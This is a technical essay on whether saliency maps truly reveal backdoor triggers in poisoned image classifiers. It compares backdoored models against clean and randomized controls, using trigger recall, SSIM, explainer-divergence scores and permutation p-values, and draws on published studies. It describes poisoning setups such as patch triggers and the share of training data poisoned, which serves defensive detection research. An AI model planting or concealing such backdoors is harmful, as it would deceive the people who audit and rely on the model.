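$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{E}) - \xi(E)}{\xi(E)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$, and $E$ and $\hat{E}$ are the maps before and after full randomization. A positive result means that the map became more complex, which Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method because the random network's output is more uncertain.

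Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this measure, reversing the original result, but no method was consistently best across the networks and datasets. Hedström and colleagues included randomly generated maps as a control. These maps usually ranked lower than they had under the original test, but Grad-CAM and two other methods sometimes ranked below them.

Hedström and colleagues also scored each version of the test from 0 to 1 for reliability, based on how its results responded to small and to disruptive changes in the images and weights. Averaged over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of saliency methods, the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61. At least one of the two newer versions beat the original in every combination, but often by a margin within the reported spread.

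They also tried randomizing from the first layer upward. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomized in either order, but the maps changed faster from the bottom up, including those of guided backpropagation. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. The order shouldn't affect a comparison that uses only the fully randomized network, because both orders end with every layer randomized.

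The entropy version cannot show whether a highlight is on the trigger, because a histogram contains no positions. A map that marks the 400 trigger pixels has the same entropy as one that marks any other 400 pixels equally strongly, so the efficient score would be zero whether the highlight stayed on the trigger or moved to the opposite corner. Smoothing is easier to adapt, because one can average the maps over noisy copies of the triggered image and compute trigger recall from the average. This would also help to detect a highlight that was only hidden by noisy gradients.

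### Does a changed network invalidate the comparison?

Yang and colleagues, who developed the BackX benchmark, object to randomization itself. They require a benchmark to leave the function being explained unchanged, a criterion they call functional mapping invariance. Randomizing the weights changes the function the network computes, so the correct explanation may change too. A difference between the saliency maps from before and after randomization could therefore come from the new function or from an unreliable method.

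The randomization test is meant to detect whether a saliency method is insensitive to the model's weights, and it has to change the function the model computes to do that. Changing the function would be a serious flaw in a test of accuracy, but insensitivity can be detected without knowing the correct answer. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in both ice water and boiling water is clearly broken, even if you don't know the exact temperature of either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

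If a saliency map stays the same after the weights are randomized, that doesn't show the method is faulty when both networks depend on the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld and Binder and colleagues give reasons to think this may happen, so their objections are stronger here than Yang and colleagues'. Covering the trigger directly tests whether the random network's output depends on those pixels.

Under Yang and colleagues' criterion, recall on a random network can't be used to score the saliency method. The trigger mask isn't the correct answer for that network, because nobody trained it to use the trigger, so a recall of 1% or 55% doesn't show whether the method failed or succeeded.

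### Interpreting and reporting the result

Recent papers still use the randomization test, but in versions whose results aren't comparable. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a test of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles the weights within layers and reports Spearman correlations. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of remote-sensing images, uses the entropy version on a fully randomized network. A low correlation and a rise in entropy describe different properties of a map, and neither shows how the map changed at a particular patch.

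For a trigger, recall on fully randomized networks and the effect of covering the patch there support these readings:

| Recall on the backdoored model | Recall on randomized networks | Effect of covering the trigger on randomized networks | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | near chance | any | the highlight depends on learned weights |
| high | high | unusually large | the method may be sound, but the highlight is no evidence of a backdoor |
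| high | high | ordinary | the method marks a patch that these networks hardly use |
| near chance | any | any | there is no highlight to explain |

The first row is the most informative, provided the result holds after smoothing. The second row is ambiguous because it doesn't show whether the backdoor contributes to the backdoored model's highlight.

A useful report would give trigger recall for signed and absolute scores, with and without smoothing, and with and without the input multiplier if the method has one. It would also state how the weights were randomized and whether any layers kept their learned values. Along with the averages, it would also show raw maps from a few random draws, so readers can see whether the patch is marked as an outline, as a filled square, or only as part of a copy of the whole photograph.

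## Drawing the same map on a clean model

Randomizing a model's weights removes both the backdoor and the model's ordinary learned reactions to the patch, so telling the two apart requires a clean model. The strength of the evidence from the clean model's map depends on how closely that model matches the backdoored one, which class the maps explain, and how one measures the difference between the maps.

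### Two models, two images

The full control takes four maps of each photograph:

| | Photograph without the trigger | Photograph with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | How much the map favours that spot anyway | How an ordinary network reacts to the patch |
| **Backdoored model** | Whether poisoned training changed the map even without a patch | The highlight to explain |

Trigger recall works for all four, since the trigger mask covers the same pixels whether or not the patch is there. Let $R_B$ and $R_C$ be the recall on the backdoored and clean models with the trigger, and $R_B^0$ and $R_C^0$ the recall without it. The part of the highlight that is specific to the backdoored model is

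$$D = (R_B - R_B^0) - (R_C - R_C^0)$$

Suppose adding the patch raises recall from 2% to 60% on the backdoored model and from 1% to 15% on the clean model. Then $D$ is 58 − 14 = 44 percentage points. Comparing recall only on the triggered images gives nearly the same result, 45 points. But if recall on the backdoored model were already 50% without the patch, $D$ would be −4 points, while the triggered images alone would still show a gap of 45. In that case, the backdoored model's map would favour that corner even without the patch. Since recall can't exceed 100%, $D$ understates the backdoor's effect when the clean model's map already marks most of the patch.

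### Training a matching clean model

The two models should differ only in the poisoned examples, so they should share the same architecture, preprocessing, training images and training schedule. How to match the data depends on whether the attacker replaces training images or adds to them. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli et al., 2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers, replaced some training images with triggered versions, which kept the training set the same size. Its clean model could therefore use the original images and the same number of training steps. If the attacker adds triggered copies instead, the backdoored model trains for more steps per pass through the data, and the clean model needs extra steps to match.

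The BackX benchmark of Yang and colleagues creates a backdoored model by retraining a benign one on a poisoned training set. The benign model is an imperfect control because it has had less training. A copy of it retrained for equally long on unpoisoned images would be a closer match. Lin and colleagues also made their backdoored networks from pretrained ones, so the same kind of control would be a closer match there too.

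Clean and backdoored models match even more closely when they share weights, because two networks trained from scratch can develop different filters for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and, in three of their four architectures, froze everything except the last fully connected layer and the batch-norm layers, so the clean and backdoored versions had identical convolutional filters.

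The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Using the same seed for both models removes one source of difference, but they still end up with different weights because some of their training images and labels differ. A single clean model can't show how much maps vary between clean models. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal networks that differed only in the seed. A sensible design would include one clean model with the backdoored model's seed and several with other seeds.

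The number of clean models limits how strong the evidence from this comparison can be. Even if the backdoored model has higher trigger recall than all $n$ clean models, another clean model would have ranked above them all with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 with one clean model and 1/13 with twelve.

The backdoored model was trained on many images containing the patch, while even a perfectly matched clean model was trained on none. The backdoored model's map could therefore mark the patch partly because the network has learned to detect it, rather than because the patch counts towards the target class. A third model, trained on the same triggered images with their correct labels, would help separate these effects. It wouldn't replace the clean model, because this training teaches a network to ignore the patch.

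### Checking that the clean model ignores the trigger

The obvious check is to measure the attack success rate on the clean model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a close relative of it, the spurious score. A spurious signal is a feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that goes with one class in the training data but has no real connection to the task. For a signal and a class $j$, the score is

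$$P\big(f(x_{\text{signal}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for an ordinary image and $x_{\text{signal}}$ is the same image with the signal added. They call a model normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested, and spurious if it is above 0.85 for one of the signals. For a backdoor, $j$ is the target class.

A model can score low even when the patch changes many of its predictions. Suppose the patch spreads the changed predictions evenly over the other classes. With ten equally common classes, it could change nearly 90% of all predictions while every class scored below 0.1. With five, it could change nearly 40%. Gu and colleagues' clean traffic-sign network did react to a patch, losing eight points of accuracy when they added the yellow square.

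It therefore makes sense to compare both the clean model's accuracy and its average target-class score with and without the patch, since the score can rise substantially without changing any prediction. A clean model that reacts to the patch can still serve as a control because $D$ subtracts its reaction, but one can't describe it as ignoring the trigger.

### Which class to explain

As with randomized networks, all four maps should explain the target class. On a triggered photograph of a dog, the backdoored model might predict "airplane" and the clean model "dog". If each map explained its own model's prediction, the maps would differ in the class explained as well as in the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also advise computing the map for the class associated with the signal.

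On the clean model, the target-class map may be blank or show a faint accidental resemblance, because the photograph may contain little evidence for that class and Grad-CAM discards negative values. A blank map fails to mark the trigger only because it marks nothing. Repeating the comparison for the true class shows whether the saliency method works on the clean model and where the evidence for the dog is. On the backdoored model, signed scores for the true class can also show whether the patch counts against "dog" as well as for "airplane". Adding the true class brings the total to eight maps per photograph.

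### Grad-CAM on four architectures

Abad and colleagues drew all eight maps for each of four architectures, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and AlexNet. They used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 128×128 pixels. The trigger was a black square in the top left corner, about ten pixels wide (8% of the image's width), which covered roughly 0.6% of the image. They poisoned 2% of the training images and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

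In GoogLeNet, the clean model's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the centre and centre-right of the photograph for both the true and the target class, with or without the trigger. The backdoored model's maps looked similar on the photograph without the trigger but shifted towards the trigger square when it was present. ResNet and VGG showed the same pattern more clearly. In all three architectures, the maps highlighted the trigger only when the backdoored model was given the photograph containing it.

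With AlexNet, the clean model's maps again changed little when the trigger appeared, but the backdoored model's map spread over the whole image instead of marking the square. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor performance on the backdoor task, since triggers in the corners generally didn't reach a high attack success rate. If the backdoor mostly fails, a map that doesn't mark the trigger may be accurate.

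The frozen layers make these comparisons more informative than they look because they limit how the clean and backdoored models can differ. For AlexNet, Abad and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers and froze the convolutional ones, so the activation grids that Grad-CAM adds up must be identical in both models for any given image. Only the weights Grad-CAM gives those grids can differ. In the other three architectures, the activations can differ too, because batch-norm layers rescale them.

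Abad and colleagues only show and describe example maps. They don't report trigger recall or any other measure, although they trained each configuration five times. They also stated beforehand what pattern they expected, and then reported that pattern for three of the four architectures. Grad-CAM's resolution also limits what the maps can show. On a 128×128 image, ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has only 4×4 cells, so a ten-pixel trigger lies inside one cell that covers a sixteenth of the picture, and a highlight there doesn't separate the trigger from its surroundings. The maps without the trigger help, because the corner isn't highlighted when it contains only background.

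### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues quantified the comparison on networks that rely on a planted signal much as a backdoored network relies on its trigger. They added the signal to training images of one class, without mislabeling any, so that the network learned to associate the signal with that class. The class corresponds to a backdoor's target class. The signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays (classified into five bone-age categories), knee X-rays (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds.

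They tested the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For each condition, they trained five models with different seeds and averaged the results. Their measures compare maps using SSIM, and each corresponds to a part of the two-by-two design:

- **K-SSD** (known spurious signal detection) compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal.
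- **FAM-GT** (false alarm measure, ground truth) makes the same comparison for the normal model's map of that image.
- **FAM** (false alarm measure) compares those two models' maps with each other.
- **CCM** (cause for concern) compares the two models' maps of images without the signal.

If a method marks the tag only when the model relies on it, K-SSD should be high and FAM-GT low. For the hospital tag, the results were:

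| Images | Method | K-SSD (spurious model) | FAM-GT (normal model) | Difference | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
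| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.59 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The methods appear to find the tag quite well in the K-SSD column, but the normal models' maps score almost as high. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better than the spurious model's did. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that the methods appear to mark the tag even when the model doesn't rely on it.

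They identify guided backpropagation as the best method at finding a known signal and the most prone to false alarms. But it has the largest average difference between spurious and normal models, 0.13, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients, 0.06 for SmoothGrad and 0.04 for the gradient. This difference would be surprising if the method's maps depended only on the picture. It fits Yona and Greenfeld's evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, even though it fails the random-weights test.

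Comparing FAM with CCM gives a rough version of $D$. FAM was higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, meaning the two models' maps were more alike with the tag than without it. For the gradient on the hand X-rays, for example, similarity was 0.51 with the tag and 0.37 without it. If only the spurious model's map reacted to the tag, adding the tag should have made the maps less alike. One explanation is that both models' maps mark the tag.

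The results for the other signals are less complete. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the spurious models' maps and the ideal map ranged from 0.59 for integrated gradients to 0.89 for guided backpropagation. For the blur, K-SSD was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets, while FAM was 0.33 to 0.73. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal reliance on a blurred background. However, another table in their appendix gives much higher similarities for the blurred hand X-rays, including 0.92 instead of 0.13 for guided backpropagation and 0.70 instead of 0.21 for the gradient. The labels suggest that both tables report the same measure, so the conclusion about blur is uncertain.

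They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible spurious signals, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model, which is a reason to want more than visual evidence in studies like Abad and colleagues'.

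### How SSIM can hide a moved highlight

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures are hard to interpret. They showed this with artificial heatmaps for a network that tells hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. Their ideal heatmap highlights only the stripe for a spurious model and only the shape for a normal one. No method could separate the models more clearly on an image with the stripe, yet the FAM was 0.990, close to perfect similarity. For heatmaps of pure noise, it was 0.996.

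Part of the reason is that SSIM averages over the whole map. With a 20×20 trigger in the corner of a 224×224 image and an SSIM window of 5×5 pixels, only 400 of the 48,400 window positions touch the trigger. Two maps that have zero similarity in those windows but are identical everywhere else still have an SSIM of 0.992. The same dilution affects rank correlation when one randomizes the weights. One should therefore compute any similarity measure inside the trigger mask, or use trigger recall.

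Area can't explain the result for noise, because two noise maps differ everywhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. Cardozo and colleagues probably got 0.996 because the scores in their heatmaps were tiny compared with the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the SSIM formula, which then dominate the result. SSIM values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the maps have the same scale.

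An ideal map of a tag is blank nearly everywhere, so a normal model's map can resemble it by being blank in the same places without marking the tag. This weakens the false-alarm finding. The FAM-GT values in the table don't show how much of the similarity comes from the tag itself, but trigger recall on the normal models would.

Cardozo and colleagues replace the similarity measure with a classifier. For each kind of signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models with different starting weights. They then trained a separate network on explanations from 70 spurious and 70 normal models to predict which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is this network's test accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. For the artificial heatmaps, the score was 0.823 for the ideal method and 0.512 for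 noise, so it separates the cases that SSIM did not.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and normal models, the classifier's average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two groups of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The last term measures the classifier's own error and can't be negative, so a weak classifier makes the explanations look less informative than they are. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy because the loss proved difficult to estimate.

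They tested integrated gradients on two sets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square in the top left corner, a stripe or noise as the signal. The square is the closest to a patch trigger. For images from classes that the signal didn't go with in training, the accuracies were:

| Signal | dSprites, signal present | dSprites, signal absent | 3dshapes, signal present | 3dshapes, signal absent |
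|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps often contain a lot of information about a planted signal, even where people can't see it. On dSprites, adding the square raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, as expected if the maps differ mainly at the square. On 3dshapes, the classifier was already perfect without the square, so the maps of spurious and normal models must differ in some general way, and the score can't show whether they also differ at the square.

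Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious signal can alter the features a network extracts from unrelated classes. The difference could also be a by-product of how they trained the two groups. Either way, a clean and a backdoored model's maps can differ in ways that don't involve the trigger. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) also found general differences between the heatmaps of clean and backdoored models, in sparsity, smoothness and persistence. To claim that a map highlights the trigger, one needs to know where the maps differ and whether the difference depends on the patch being present.

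### Twelve normal models as a yardstick

Denain and Steinhardt took the variation between normal models into account. They compared 24 unusual ResNet-50 networks, six of them backdoored, with their 12 normal ones. The backdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by at most one percentage point. For a network $f$ and an image $x$, their anomaly score is

$$A(f,x) = \frac{\text{average distance from } f\text{'s map to the normal models' maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal models' maps}}$$

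They measured distance with LPIPS, which compares two images using features that another trained network extracts from them. A score well above 1 means the map is more unusual than a change of seed would explain.

Their detection test used 50 ordinary photographs without triggers. A method counted as detecting a backdoored network if the network's average anomaly score was higher than that of all 12 normal models. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored networks, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM three each, and integrated gradients one. These numbers depend heavily on the distance measure. When two other networks were used to compute the LPIPS features, guided backpropagation detected one of the six with one network and five with the other. Ordinary photographs therefore give an unreliable sign of a backdoor, which is unsurprising if the backdoor does little until the trigger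 appears.

The other test checked whether 40 triggered photographs had higher anomaly scores than 40 ordinary ones. Denain and Steinhardt report the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random ordinary one (chance is 50%). It was 100% for guided backpropagation on all six networks, 94% to 99% for integrated gradients, 95% to 99% for Grad-CAM and 96% to 100% for Guided Grad-CAM. This test works much like $D$, because the score compares the backdoored model with clean ones and the AUROC compares images with and without the trigger.

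Denain and Steinhardt call this test localization, but it locates unusual images, not pixels, and a map could become very unusual without marking the trigger. They also explained whichever class each network predicted, so on triggered images the backdoored network's map explained a different class from most of the normal networks' maps. This difference alone could raise the anomaly score. It is less likely to account for the result of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class, as Selvaraju and colleagues found with the cat and the dog. Repeating the test with the target class fixed would show whether the difference accounts for the other methods' results.

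They designed both tests to be easy, so they caution against drawing strong conclusions when a method passes. Their normal models differ only in the random seed, and half of the backdoors used poison in 30% to 50% of the training data. A backdoor that uses 1% may be harder to detect.

Another experiment by Denain and Steinhardt shows how the comparison between images can fail. They printed the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of some training images. When 10%, 30% or 50% of the images had a number, integrated gradients distinguished numbered from ordinary images with an AUROC of 77% to 85%. When all of them had one, the AUROC fell to 42%, which surprised them. A network trained only on numbered images may also behave abnormally when the number is missing, so that both groups of images get high anomaly scores. $D$ could be small for the same reason if a backdoor strongly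 affects the network's behavior on ordinary images.

### When the patch covers the object

A clean model's saliency map may correctly mark a trigger. A square over a dog's face hides features the network uses to recognize the dog, and the gradient there can be large because small changes to those pixels would affect the score for "dog". If the clean model's map marks the patch for this reason, $D$ would be smaller than for the same trigger on the background.

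Abad and colleagues avoided this problem in their maps by placing the trigger in the corner, but corner triggers don't always work well. On TinyImageNet, most of their triggers were effective only in the middle of the image, perhaps because the objects are less often centred. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, small triggers were less effective in the middle than in the corners.

If the trigger has to cover part of the object, one can draw the maps again for both models with a different patch of the same size in the same place. A square with the trigger's pixels in shuffled order would do, since it hides the same area and has the same colours. Suppose the clean model's trigger recall is 30% with either patch, while the backdoored model's is 70% with the trigger and 32% with the shuffled version. Hiding the object would account for about 30 points on both models, and about 38 points on the backdoored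 model would be specific to the trigger. One also has to check how often the shuffled patch activates the backdoor, because Ya and colleagues found many patterns that worked in place of the original trigger. A substitute that works equally well would give high recall for the same reason as the trigger.

Comparing the clean model's maps for "dog" and the target class helps show whether the patch matters because it hides the dog or because it resembles the target class. If the patch matters only because it hides the dog, it should affect mainly the map for "dog". If it gets high positive scores in the map for the target class, it may resemble part of that class, as a yellow square might resemble part of a yellow sign. An attacker could deliberately choose such a trigger, and the clean model's map would then highlight it even in an empty corner of the image.

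## Reading the three maps together

Suppose someone stamps a 20×20 trigger on a set of photographs, computes target-class saliency maps for a backdoored, a clean and a randomized model, and measures each model's average trigger recall at $k = 0.8\%$. Random maps would have an expected recall of 0.008. The table shows invented results for four saliency methods.

| Backdoored model | Clean model | Randomized model | Reading |
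|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | The method marks the patch regardless of the model |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | The highlight depends on learned weights, but hardly on the backdoor |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | The highlight depends on the backdoored weights |
| 0.05 | any | any | The method misses the trigger |

Anyone who drew maps only on the backdoored model would rate three of these methods equally good, since a recall of 0.70 is almost ninety times the recall expected by chance.

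With values of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.62, a network with randomized weights, which has learned nothing, produces nearly the whole highlight. The method may still respond to the model elsewhere in the image, but its highlight on this patch provides almost no evidence about the backdoor.

Recall of 0.70 on the backdoored model, 0.60 on the clean model and 0.02 on the randomized model is the result most likely to mislead. The clean model's recall shows that ordinary training is enough to produce most of the highlight, but someone who ran only the randomized control would see recall fall from 0.70 to 0.02 and conclude that the map had found the backdoor. The map may be correct on both trained models, for instance if the patch looks a little like the target class. But an inspector who treated such a highlight as a sign of tampering would also have flagged the clean model.

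The values for the three maps are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.01, so only the backdoored model's map marks the patch. If the backdoored and clean models are otherwise well matched, the poisoned examples are the remaining explanation for the difference between their maps.

Subtracting one model's recall from the next gives a rough breakdown of where the recall comes from. If recall is 0.70 for the backdoored model, 0.60 for the clean model and 0.02 for the randomized model, the method and the picture contribute 0.02, ordinary training adds 0.58 and the poisoning adds 0.10. If the three recalls are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.01, the contributions are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.65.

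A recall of 0.05 on the backdoored model is six times chance, but the map still misses 380 of the 400 trigger pixels. The obvious explanation is a poor saliency method, but the backdoor may have failed on those photographs, which can be checked with the attack success rate. The network may also have learned only a small part of the patch, in which case, as Ya and colleagues point out, a highly effective method can score low.

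The three values could also be 0.70 on the backdoored model, 0.05 on the clean one and 0.62 on the randomized ones. This could happen if the method copies the picture on a random network but training makes the clean network discard the patch. The clean result should count for more here, because the clean model is much more like the backdoored model than a random network is. The highlight is therefore still evidence of the backdoor. But the randomized result shows that the method can highlight the patch without a backdoor, so it would be wise to train more clean models before relying on the 0.05.

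### How many reference networks

A clean model's recall of 0.05 might be a fluke of its random seed. With several clean models, one can see how much recall varies without a backdoor and where the backdoored model's score falls in that range. If $b$ of $n$ clean models have a recall at least as high as the backdoored model's, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

The p-value is the probability that the backdoored model would rank at least this high if the poisoning had no effect on recall. In that case, its recall would come from the same distribution as that of the $n$ clean models, and it would be equally likely to land at any of the $n+1$ ranks. The p-value therefore can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, even if the backdoored model ranks above every clean model. It takes at least 19 clean models to reach 0.05, and 99 to reach 0.01.

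*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains that the added 1 counts the observed score as one of the draws, which keeps the test valid for any number of references. Without it, the formula becomes $b/n$, which gives zero when no clean model does as well and produces too many false alarms. With 20 clean models and a threshold of 0.05, $b/n$ counts the backdoored model as exceptional if at most one clean model does as well. That happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout genomics, where researchers compare a result with versions of it from randomly shuffled data.

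Adding references can make an effect harder to detect, as that paper's title suggests. With 19 to 38 clean models, the backdoored model has to beat all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05. With 39, it can still reach 0.05 if one clean model matches it. If 1% of all clean models would match its recall, the chance of reaching 0.05 is 83% with 19 clean models, 68% with 38 and 94% with 39. It therefore makes sense to use 19, 39 or 59 clean models and to fix the number beforehand.

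The sample size $n$ is the number of networks, not photographs, so one should average over the photographs for each network before ranking. It is better to rank the rise in recall when the patch appears than recall itself, because some maps highlight the patch's corner even without the patch.

The references also have to be independent draws under the hypothesis being tested, as Phipson and Smyth assume. Clean models therefore need the same training recipe as the backdoored model, with fresh seeds and no poisoned data. If all the networks start from one pretrained network, the comparison can still be fair, but the conclusion applies only to models made from that network.

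Randomized networks need no training, so a thousand draws are practical. However, their p-value only tests whether recall is higher than untrained weights would give. This test is much easier to pass, because ordinary training can raise recall above that level, as in the invented example of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.02. To claim that a highlight depends on the backdoor and not just on the method, one can require the backdoored model to pass both the clean-model and randomized-weight tests at 0.05. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because failing either test blocks the claim.

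Trying several saliency methods and reporting whichever passes requires a correction. For seven methods, the simplest correction divides the threshold by seven, which raises the minimum number of clean reference models from 19 to 139. Training 139 models is a lot of work for one trigger, so choosing the method in advance is usually better.

Researchers who plant the backdoors themselves can use fewer models by training three backdoored and three clean ones and comparing the average recall of the two groups. Six models can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the poisoning has no effect, each split is equally likely to show the largest difference in the expected direction, so a complete separation of the groups in that direction gives $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. With four models in each group, it gives $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$. The result applies to the saliency method and the training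 recipe, which is usually the aim when testing a method, whereas ranking one model among 19 gives a result about that particular model.

None of these p-values measures the size of the effect. If 19 clean models have recalls between 0.61 and 0.69, a backdoored model with a recall of 0.70 ranks above all of them, which gives p = 0.05. The p-value would be the same if the clean models' recalls were between 0.01 and 0.09. In the first case, the clean models already highlight the trigger, and poisoning raises recall by about 0.05. The raw recalls therefore belong next to the p-value, preferably as one dot per network.

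### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) makes the wider argument for testing explanations against random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

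Méloux and colleagues argue that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems, because they give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose running the whole analysis on many randomized copies of the network and counting the original result as a finding only if it stands out from the results on those copies. Their p-value is the same $(b+1)/(n+1)$, with the randomized networks as the references.

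In their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues used probes rather than saliency maps. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activations. In one experiment, they trained probes on the layers of BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, then trained the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The lowest possible p-value with 100 copies was 0.0099, so there were enough copies for a significant result to be possible.

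The next experiment used probes to predict the part of speech of each word. All layers seemed informative when compared with always guessing the most common answer, but only the middle layers did when compared with the random copies. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input and remains after passing through random layers.

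A third experiment measured this input effect directly. It used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input representations alone explained about 45% of the variation ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). When Méloux and colleagues kept those representations but randomized the layers above, the probes still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 at the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

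Like the place names, the trigger patch is plainly visible in the input before the network processes it, so a comparison with chance credits the network with what was already in the picture. In the invented case of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.62, a recall of 0.70 is far above the chance level of 0.008 but only slightly above 0.62.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a score other than trigger recall, the correlation between each saliency map and the measured effects of changing the input to the same network. This addresses the objection that a randomized network computes a different function and so has a different correct map. However, a perfect method would have a correlation of 1 on the trained network and on every randomized one, so the trained network would tie with all the references and the p-value would be 1. The correlation is a useful measure of accuracy on one network, but ranking it against the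 correlations from randomized networks would penalize methods that are accurate on all of them. Trigger recall doesn't have this problem when the question is whether a highlight is evidence of a backdoor, because a highlight that also appears on networks without a backdoor is poor evidence even if it is accurate.

Besides full randomization, the comparisons they list include reinitializing a single block, training on shuffled labels, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each rules out a different explanation, and they ask researchers to report which was used. They describe the ideal reference as a network with the original's architecture but without the specific mechanism under study. For a backdoor, a clean model fits that description better than a random network, which also lacks every other learned mechanism.

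They call removing dead-salmon results "a low bar". A result that beats random networks can still be wrong, and for saliency maps we can say fairly precisely how.

### Switching the backdoor off

Suppose the backdoor relies entirely on the right half of a square trigger, and a map marks only the left half. Trigger recall could be 0.50 on the backdoored model, 0.03 on the clean model and 0.01 on randomized ones. The map passes both controls because it depends on the backdoored weights, but it misses every pixel the backdoor uses. Many different maps can depend on the weights. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which small changes to an image alter the map arbitrarily without changing the prediction.

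To find out whether the marked pixels matter, one has to change them and watch the model's output. The BackX benchmark of Yang and colleagues does this by putting pixels of the original photograph back. With $x'$ for the triggered image, $x$ for the original, and $m_k$ for a grid that is 1 on the $k$% highest-scored pixels and 0 elsewhere, the restored image is

$$x_k = (1 - m_k)\,x' + m_k\,x$$

The backdoored model then classifies $x_k$. If the map highlights the part of the input that activates the backdoor, the model should stop predicting the target class at a small $k$.

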